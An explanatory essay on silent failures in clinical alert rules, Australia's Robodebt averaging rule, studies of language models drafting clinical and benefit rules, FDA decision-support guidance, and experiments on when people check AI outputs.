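Statistical monitoring can find some faults without anyone reading the rules. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes a comparison of six methods that look for unusual changes in alert counts, all of which detected known malfunctions. But known faults are easier to find than new ones. A sudden stop, like that of the lead reminder, is also much easier to notice than a slow decline, and a rule that never worked has no normal alert count to compare with.

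Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring, retesting old rules after every upgrade, and having someone other than the author test each rule. They also want the software that manages drug codes to show which rules a change will affect. A hospital could also regularly repeat Wright's accidental test, using a fictitious patient who should trigger the alert. Staff would have to enter her prescription again through the live system each time, because the record of a test patient created in 2008 would have kept code 40 and continued to trigger the reminder throughout the fault.

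### Too many alerts

Irrelevant alerts can make doctors ignore useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* attributes it mainly to the many irrelevant or low-priority alerts that current systems generate. Alert fatigue also makes silent failures harder to detect, since a doctor who dismisses most reminders is unlikely to notice that one has stopped.

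A common measure is the override rate, the share of alerts after which the doctor goes ahead anyway. Faulty alert rules can produce a high rate even when doctors are careful. The researchers estimated that about 74 per cent of the alerts during the antiplatelet fault were surplus, so a doctor who judged every one correctly would have overridden about three in four. The surplus was about 69 per cent across all alerts during the faulty upgrade, and 94 per cent for a reminder about chlamydia screening.

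A doctor can also act on an alert that she appears to override. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical activity, and this can lead to a dangerous rhythm. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) found that doctors at Geneva's university hospitals tended to respond to warnings about this risk by monitoring the patient, without changing the treatment. A hospital that counted every unchanged prescription as an override would wrongly conclude that these warnings had little effect.

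The usual remedy is to make the rules more specific, but each new condition must then be maintained. For example, a rule about a drug's effects on the whole body should not trigger an alert for a skin cream that barely enters the bloodstream, so the rule needs a list of the relevant routes, or ways of taking the drug. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving route information. Some caused false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body.

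### Language models that draft the rules

Writing clinical rules takes a lot of expert time. *PathWISE* (2026) mentions one project that needed specialists to help write 296 rules. Language models could do much of this work, and three studies from 2026 give some idea of how well.

Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk. They compared these rules with 41 that senior clinicians had written for a monitoring system used in two hospitals. They applied both sets to the same 3,277 health reports from 109 patients and measured the share of reports that both sets put in the same category.

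When the researchers did not specify which symptoms and measurements to use, only 6 of 20 attempts produced rules that they could compare with the clinicians' rules, and those 6 agreed with them on 2 to 26 per cent of reports. When the researchers did specify them, average agreement ranged from 32 to 82 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt. Results also varied widely between runs. Ten attempts by Claude 4 Sonnet with the same prompting method scored from 2 to 85 per cent.

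The models had to guess cut-offs that one team of clinicians had chosen, and another team might have chosen differently, so these scores do not measure medical accuracy. Newer models are also much stronger. But the generated rules often failed to mark a report as "uncertain" when data were missing, an error worth checking for in any system. A patient who had not entered her oxygen level could receive a risk category as if the report were complete. The amiodarone fault was similar, because the system treated an unrecognised drug as one the patient did not take.

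A model does better when it has a guideline to translate. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate cancer guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales. The model listed the medical terms, defined the relationships between them, and then wrote 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. One rule recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or new diabetes.

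Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and judged most correct. Invented content was rare, and the most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent". The study describes incomplete rules as "still clinically effective". That seems generous if the missing word determines how soon a patient with possible cancer gets a scan.

The researchers also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 fictional patients. A language model extracted the facts from each description, and a solver worked out the recommendations. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its recommendations that were right with the share of the right recommendations that it made, was 82.5 per cent. That is a promising first draft, but a hospital could not use it without correction. The score also doesn't separate errors in the rules from errors in reading the patient descriptions, which need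 different fixes.

### Rules that make the decision

Once the rules exist, a program can apply them, or a language model can read the guideline and make the decision. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rule code, which the researchers tested, reviewed by hand and then froze. In their system, a small language model extracts the facts from a patient's record, the rule program chooses the treatment path, and the model writes up the answer. The refund assistant that fills in a form works the same way.

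On one set of guideline cases, the system reached the reference conclusion 96.3 per cent of the time with one small model and 92.2 per cent with another. The best method that left the decision to the same models scored 83.7 and 75.0 per cent. On a second set, the system's lead was less than half a percentage point, partly because the rules often left several options open. It still needed only two model calls per case, compared with about 21 for a method in which several model "specialists" discuss the patient.

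On a third test set, the system had to determine the stage of a lung cancer from the patient's record. It beat its competitors but was right in only 18 to 32 per cent of cases. Because the program calculates the stage by fixed rules, most of the errors probably arose when the model extracted the facts. The answering models were also very small, with seven or eight billion weights. Lu and colleagues did not test whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 could follow the guidelines without the rule program, so we can infer little from the results about how much the strongest models would gain from it.

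### Whether models make upkeep cheaper

None of these three studies tested upkeep, because each evaluated the rules it produced without any later change in codes or guidelines. Faster drafting would not have helped much with the amiodarone fault, because correcting the rule took a day, but the hospital didn't know for more than three years that it needed correcting. An ordinary search for every rule that used code 40 would have found the problem in 2009.

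Language models could be more useful when a guideline changes. A model could compare the new text with the existing rules and suggest, for example, that the interval between thyroid tests should be six months instead of a year. A doctor can check that single change quickly. Asking the model to rewrite all the rules would be riskier, because it might alter rules that the new guideline didn't affect. A solver like the one in the Texas experiment could list the cases where the old and new rules give different results, for the doctor to judge.

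If drafting alert rules becomes very easy, hospitals may also write many more of them. They would then have to maintain the codes and data feeds each new rule uses, and each rule may add to the alerts that doctors already ignore.

A hospital could instead have a language model read each patient's record and decide whether a thyroid test is due. The model would have the advantage of recognising the word "amiodarone" whatever code the drug had. But *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* points out that a model's output depends on the wording of the prompt, the surrounding text and the model's settings. A fault might therefore affect a few patients with unusual notes and barely change the total number of reminders, which would make it even harder to detect than the one in Boston.

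It may be better to use the model to check the rule. Each week, it could read a sample of records and list the patients who need a test, and staff could compare its list with the reminders that appeared. If the model listed a patient by mistake, staff would lose a few minutes, but a real disagreement could have exposed the amiodarone fault in late 2010. Hospitals would need to test how many false alarms this produces before relying on it.

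### The FDA's condition that doctors can review the basis

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. By law, software for health professionals is not classed as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information such as records and guidelines. It must support the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

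The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document revised in January, explains how a developer can meet this last condition. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling disclose:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs about the patient, and how good that information has to be
- how the developers built and validated it, in plain language, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
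- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if the developer explains it well. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not defined which decisions count as urgent.

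Two of the FDA's examples show what the condition requires. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure meets it by naming the guideline, showing how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reporting any missing information. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram doesn't meet the condition, despite being trained on 100,000 cases, because it doesn't disclose enough about its inputs or training data, and doctors can't tell which factors most influenced a recommendation.

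The FDA also gives the example of a reminder to order a regular blood test for patients with diabetes, which is very similar to the thyroid alert. A doctor can easily review such a reminder, but only if it appears. The FDA recognises that people who rely on automation may fail to act because nothing prompted them. But its advice to report missing data would not have helped in Boston, because each new patient's record contained a valid drug code and only the rule was out of date.

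The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once and never mentions language models, so developers have to work out how the condition applies to these models. A system like Lu and colleagues' has a good chance of meeting the condition because it can show which guideline criteria the patient met. It would also have to show the facts the model extracted from the record, since a doctor who sees only the rules wouldn't notice if the model had misread a scan report.

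It is less clear whether a model that answers directly qualifies for this exemption. Such a model can cite a guideline and list the patient's relevant details, and a doctor with enough time can use these to judge the recommendation for herself. That may be enough if "basis" means the evidence for the recommendation. But the mammogram example suggests that "basis" also includes the factors that influenced the output, and a model may not report those accurately. The FDA would need to say which meaning it intends. Chatbots that advise patients cannot use the exemption, because it covers only software for professionals.

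In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the proposal to classify risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 responses.

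Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the model, which a hospital can't inspect or retrain. But a maker may never learn that a hospital has changed a drug code or adopted a new guideline, so the hospital would still have to report such changes or test their effects itself.

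## Robodebt: a readable rule that was wrong

The amiodarone reminder was medically sound but stopped working when a drug code changed. Other rules are wrong from the start, like the one behind Robodebt, the scheme the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. Robodebt involved no generative AI, but it is a good test of the claim that readable rules get corrected, because its main rule fits in one sentence and government lawyers had objected to it before the scheme began.

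### From a year's pay to a fortnightly debt

Under Australia's Social Security Act, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported a total for each worker to the tax office. The final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, describes how the scheme used these figures. Part of it appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

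A program compared the employer's total with the earnings the recipient had reported. If they differed, the department sent her a letter telling her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply or couldn't account for the difference, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculated her benefit as if she had earned that amount in each one. If the new figure was lower than what she had received, the department treated the excess as a debt.

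Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, $13,000 in all, and then lost her job. She claimed unemployment benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June and truthfully reported no earnings. Under a simplified version of the income limits of the time, the first $60 earned in a fortnight has no effect on the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

| January to June | What happened | What the program assumed |
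|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Earnings above the limit | $0 | $440 |
| Reduction in benefit per fortnight | $0 | $220 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,860 |

The department would add the scheme's 10 per cent penalty and demand $3,146 from someone who owed nothing. If her employer had told the tax office that she worked from July to December, the program would have assigned no earnings to the months when she was on benefit. But employers didn't have to give dates more exact than the financial year.

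Such work patterns were common among the people the scheme targeted. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains at Austaxpolicy that people who didn't work standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. This was especially true of students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The department had compared the same records for years, but only to decide which files to examine. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments before raising a debt. Robodebt treated the average as sufficient evidence. It began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers had reviewed. The department wanted to handle most of them without staff.

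Recipients therefore had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work done five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients contacted the department, so it could expect to apply averaging to most of them by default. Replying didn't always help. The woman in the example could log on, truthfully confirm that she had earned $13,000 that year, and still get the debt, because nothing warned her that the program would spread the total over the whole year.

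### The same objection in 2014 and 2019

Social Services, the separate department responsible for benefits policy, asked its lawyers for advice when it heard about the proposal in late 2014. They warned that the Act required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Both groups identified these problems from a description of the rule, before the first pilot.

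In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should work on the proposal and the necessary changes. By 3 March, officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that said no new law was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

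The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading staff at Social Services while they prepared this submission. It reached the same conclusion about a second official, who had misled the Ombudsman, the officer who investigates complaints about government agencies. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison.

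The Ombudsman's investigation was probably the best chance to stop the scheme after its launch. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging. The Ombudsman received the 2014 legal advice, but the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman had been falsely told the advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

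Some recipients also challenged their debts at a tribunal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions, but each decision settled only one person's debt. The department kept applying the rule to everyone else.

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the Act. Lawyers at Social Services had raised essentially the same objection almost five years earlier. In November, the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister,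 apologised that June.

The Australian Government accepted in its response to the Royal Commission that existing checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, the scheme has cost it more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which covers a further settlement approved in June. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The government plans to exempt the payments from income tests, which could otherwise reduce any benefits the recipients still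 receive. The company that funded the class action has appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

### Who read the rule, and who could change it

Anyone could have understood the averaging rule, but the people who could have stopped it often didn't see it. The Cabinet paper left it out, and the letters to recipients didn't explain it. The lawyers and tribunal members who did see it identified the flaw, but they couldn't change the rule for everyone. The claim that readable rules get corrected assumes that the people who read a rule can change it, or that those who can change it will listen to them.

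Readability also would not have helped an auditor who tested the program only against its own specification. The program divided the totals as its designers intended, so that test would have found no fault in the averaging. To find the error, someone had to compare the specification with the Act.

Once the government accepted the objection, however, the explicit rule made the remedy much simpler. Every debt that relied on averaging lacked the evidence the law required, so nobody had to work out what each person had earned. The department had probably overpaid some of these people, but an average could not show which ones.

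Other faults in the scheme were harder to trace. The software sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice, and sometimes it deleted earnings that a recipient had already declared. Someone would have to check the individual file to find these errors, because they do not appear in the averaging rule.

### Language models that write benefit rules

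Governments can now write explicit benefit rules faster with generative AI. Ariel Kennan, Lisa Singh and colleagues at Georgetown University tested this in 2024 and early 2025 for *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published by Digital Government Hub. They used rules from seven US states for SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which pays for their health care. Their main model was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models, so its types of error are more informative than its error rates.

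In one experiment, the model filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the states' policy manuals, it got every income and asset limit wrong, although it correctly filled in the work requirements, which vary less between states. With passages from the manuals, it filled in nearly everything correctly. But the database lacked the passage on how long a household in Georgia can receive benefits before it must reapply, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the entry blank.

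In another experiment, the model explained eligibility using the full manuals. For SNAP, its answers earned 83 to 97 per cent of the available marks for accuracy, depending on the state, but only 35 to 63 per cent for completeness. The two markers were not experts in state policy, but the gap still suggests that a reviewer should spend more time looking for missing conditions than for false statements.

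The researchers then had the model write a program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt, and a sequence in which the model summarised the policy, outlined the program and then wrote it. The detailed prompt worked best, but its program was only partly correct. The sequence did worse because each step carried over the omissions of the one before, and the final program didn't run.

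| Error | Effect | Would a caseworker notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The program uses the applicant's school status but never asks for it | The program stops | Yes, because it gives no result |
| The summary omits exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who are unfit for work or care for a child under six | Exempt people have to register | Perhaps, if she knows the exemption or the applicant objects |
| The outline exempts everyone who cares for another person | Some people who should register don't | Probably not, because the applicant has no reason to object |
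| The program contains fixed limits | Results become wrong when the limits change | Not at first, and later only if she knows the new limits |

The last column is a judgement, since the researchers did not test caseworkers. But it suggests that complaints are a poor way to find errors in an applicant's favour. Such errors can also hurt people later, if the agency finds them and asks for the money back.

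In a more recent experiment on planning law, *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) compared programs written by GPT-5.1 with 95 official ones that tell people in the Netherlands whether a project needs a permit. On average, the generated programs gave the official result in only 51 to 53 per cent of test scenarios. Telling the model which questions to ask and which results to produce made the structure of its programs much more like that of the official ones. But similar structure did not guarantee the same results, so a reviewer cannot approve a program just because its structure looks familiar.

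These scores are much worse than GPT-6's on US tax returns in the earlier experiment, where the model could correct its code against returns that people had already completed. Graus switched off step-by-step reasoning and gave the model no such feedback. The Georgetown researchers also lacked test cases written by policy experts, and regard this as a limitation. An agency that has such cases should test a generated rule against them before relying on it.

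### Shared errors and scattered ones

An agency could instead have a model read the policy and either decide each case or advise the caseworker who does. Code for America (2026), a non-profit organisation, is working with Anthropic on tools to advise SNAP caseworkers. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), the best model answered 71.7 per cent of questions about SNAP correctly. Newer models may do better, but the pattern of their errors matters as well as the number.

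Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases with one rule, which has a 99 per cent chance of getting every case right and a 1 per cent chance of getting every case wrong. The agency will probably make no errors, but it could make 100,000. If a model instead decides each case separately, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error, it will almost certainly make between 900 and 1,100 errors. The expected number is 1,000 either way. Errors that tend to occur together, as they do under the shared rule, are called correlated.

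Scattered errors are easier to find by running cases twice. If a model gives different answers, at least one must be wrong, whereas a rule program will give the same wrong answer every time. A random sample also works fairly well. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, a careful check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. But correcting that error doesn't fix the others, and the agency would have to review all 100,000 cases to find them.

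An error shared by every decision is easy to miss without the right test case, because the decisions all agree with one another and with the rule. Testing Robodebt on the woman who worked for half the year would have exposed the fault at once, provided that the tester knew she owed nothing. The agency could then have corrected the rule, rerun it on every past case and listed the people whose results changed.

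A model can, however, get the same case wrong every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. It then got the seven failed cases wrong in all 70 reruns, ten per case. An agency that relied on repetition to find errors would have missed these. A prompt aimed at the problem reduced the number of eligible applicants the model rejected from seven to four, but led it to approve 20 who were ineligible.

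By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. That is good for new applicants but makes earlier ones harder to help. An agency that discovered the fault in May could not have found the people affected by rerunning their cases, because the updated model would have got most of them right. The agency would have needed a record of each decision and the reasons for it, or a supplier that kept old versions available.

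Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine that avoids such changes, and it got all 225 cases in their benchmark right. They acknowledge that this score follows from applying its written rules consistently. Robodebt's averaging rule could also have scored perfectly on such a test if the expected answers had come from that same rule.

An independent encoding of the law would be a stronger check. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes something close to this for SNAP in California. It encodes the state's eligibility rules and tests whether they support the reason an agency gives an applicant for its decision. This could expose a program that departs from the rules in thousands of cases. But the encoded rules come from the state's own administrative manual, so if the manual misstated the law, as Robodebt's rule did, the check would miss the error.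 Catching it would require encoding the statute separately and comparing it with the manual.

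## Experiments on whether people check what they are shown

Many safeguards for AI systems rely on a person to make the final check, such as a lawyer who opens the cited case or a pharmacist who approves a new link. The lawyer in *Farris* could have opened every decision his brief cited, yet he missed three false quotations. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a system's wrong answer. Several experiments have tested when people do this and what makes them check.

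### When checking pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In money terms, a simplified version of their account is:

check if (chance of an error × loss from an error) > cost of checking

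If a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an unnoticed error costs $100, a check that always finds the error is worth $5. If the system is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, the same check is worth only 50 cents.

Suppose checking an answer takes $2 of effort. With the first system, a sensible reader checks all 1,000 answers and catches all 50 errors. With the second, she checks none and misses all five errors, so the more reliable system leaves more errors unnoticed. She is still better off, because she loses $500 instead of spending $2,000 on checks. But the loss often falls on someone else. If an error costs an applicant $100 and the caseworker only $10, the caseworker has reason to spend at most 50 cents on a check, even with the first system.

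A knowledge structure can change both the cost of checking an answer and the value of checking it. Suppose an unsourced answer takes $8 of research to check, so nobody checks it at a 5 per cent error rate. A link to the source might cut the cost to $1, which would make checking worthwhile. But if the source also helped the model cut its error rate to 0.5 per cent, checking would no longer be worth $1. To keep people checking, a developer has to bring the cost of a check down at least to the value of making one.

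### Mazes with a wrong exit

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

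On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no measurable difference to overreliance. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, the odds that a participant accepted a wrong exit were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it. For example, if half of the participants accepted a wrong exit without the route, about 15 per cent would accept it with the route. The estimate is rough, since the 95 per cent interval is 2.4 to 16.

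The format of the route also affected overreliance. When the AI gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), the odds of overreliance were about five times as high as when it highlighted the route, and no lower than when it gave no route. In a small exploratory test, the highlighting turned blue once the route had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

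Participants' odds of overreliance also fell by a factor of about 2.5 when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants gave up more pay for a highlighted route than for a written one.

These results fit the account well, but a maze is a favourable case because the route always exposed the error and participants needed no expertise to see it. The researchers also kept the AI's accuracy constant and didn't tell participants what it was. The studies therefore didn't test the prediction that people check a more reliable system less, which is still an inference from the account.

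### What an explanation has to make easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more broadly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Many AI explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that most influenced a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Someone can read the list and still not know whether the prediction is right.

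Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks, looking for cases where a person and an AI working as a team did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations in 24 of the tasks did not let people verify the AI's answer. The team did better in only three of these, and in all three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five tasks, the explanations did allow verification, and the team did better every time. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

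The table applies their test to three kinds of output. The times are rough estimates.

| Output | What a reader can verify | Time | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through a maze | The route reaches the exit | Seconds | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Citation of a court decision | The court decided what the answer says | Minutes to an hour | Whether a later court overruled it |
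| Derivation that applies forty rules | Each step follows from its rule | More than an hour | Whether a rule or fact is wrong or missing |

Verification works best in the maze, but Fok and Weld point out that even here it can be one-sided. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a route to one of three exits does little to show which exit is nearest.

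Similarly, a lawyer can confirm that a court said what the answer claims if she reads the decision itself, but she needs a citator or further research to find out whether the case is still good law. A link to the exact paragraph would make it easier to check what the court said, but not whether the case is still good law.

The forty-rule derivation does worst, although it contains the most detail. At two minutes a rule, a caseworker needs 80 minutes to read it, which costs $40 if her time is worth $30 an hour. If the error rate is 5 per cent, reading it is worth the money only when an error costs more than $800. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, that threshold rises to $8,000. If she misjudges 1 per cent of the steps, she also has about a one in three chance of misjudging at least one of the forty.

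A program can check the logic of the same forty steps in a fraction of a second, so she would do better to read the few facts that the system took from the applicant's form. If the derivation groups its rules under headings, as DARPA's CLARA programme requires, she can also open just the part she doubts.

### Citations that people rarely open

Experiments with language models show that a citation can influence people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other people's questions.

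Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. A program found even the relevant links by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer, so they were not the chatbot's sources.

Ding and colleagues say that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The paper doesn't test whether the 0.13-point increase differs from zero. It also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

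Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about one in ten. Holding the mouse over a link to see its web address was enough to count as a check. They put less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because people look at a link when they already doubt the answer. Those who checked a random link did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people that directly measured whether people accept wrong answers, which trust ratings do not show. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph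 of explanation, some with three links to real and generally accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, while sources increased it for right answers and reduced it for wrong ones. Fok and Weld's argument predicts this, because the sources let people verify the answer and the explanations mostly restated it at greater length.

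The best choice for a developer depends on how often the system is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would answer about 77 per cent of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, and 71 per cent with sources alone. But with both they would also accept slightly more of the AI's errors, about 38 per 1,000 answers compared with 34, which a developer who tested only overall accuracy would not notice.

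Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in every question that offered them. When Theta was wrong, even the people who clicked were right only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The gap may simply reflect that the people who clicked were more careful.

Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants could have refuted these answers from the text alone, but they accepted 69.7 per cent of them, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in a few questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the gap.

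### Doctors and wrong advice

Professionals know more and have more at stake than paid volunteers, but they can also rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The review reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

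A radiologist can verify such a suggestion only by reading the mammogram herself, so the AI saves her effort only if she trusts it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that users tend to defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

Explanations may not protect people from an AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The doctors with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so their review added no measurable safety.

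*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) examined the effect of citations. In the study, 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with advice from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34 per cent when it had none. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92 per cent when it had none.

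These figures don't prove that the citations caused the change. The physicians themselves judged whether each source supported the answer, and a doctor who already found the advice convincing may have been more willing to say so. Even so, a fall from 92 to 35 per cent is a serious concern for any assurance case that relies on doctors to catch errors.

This result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that sources helped people reject wrong answers. The sources in their experiment usually contained the right answer, so a person who opened one could discover the error. The doctors had trouble when a source seemed to support the wrong advice, much as a real court case can seem to support a legal claim but contradict it a few pages later.

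### Finding errors in formal rules

People who do read a formal rule may still miss what is wrong with it, but few researchers have tested this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that called a type of formal specification interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone but the paper's own authors. The few earlier experiments they found on reading such specifications used people who already had some training.

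Siu and colleagues asked 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to check rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which states what must be true at given times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them. They earned a bonus for each correct answer.

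Suppose the rules say that a robot must reach the flag and be at home, each at some point in the first 20 moves. A robot that waits at home, then goes to the flag and stays there, obeys both rules but doesn't bring the flag back. A reader who imagines the obvious winning plan will approve the rules, because to see the mistake she has to look for a plan that obeys them and still loses.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve the rules they saw, and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. This bias is worrying in a safety reviewer, whose main job is to find rules that allow a loss.

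Participants worked with all three formats: formulas, decision trees and line-by-line translations into plain English. They tended to prefer the translations, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, though they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

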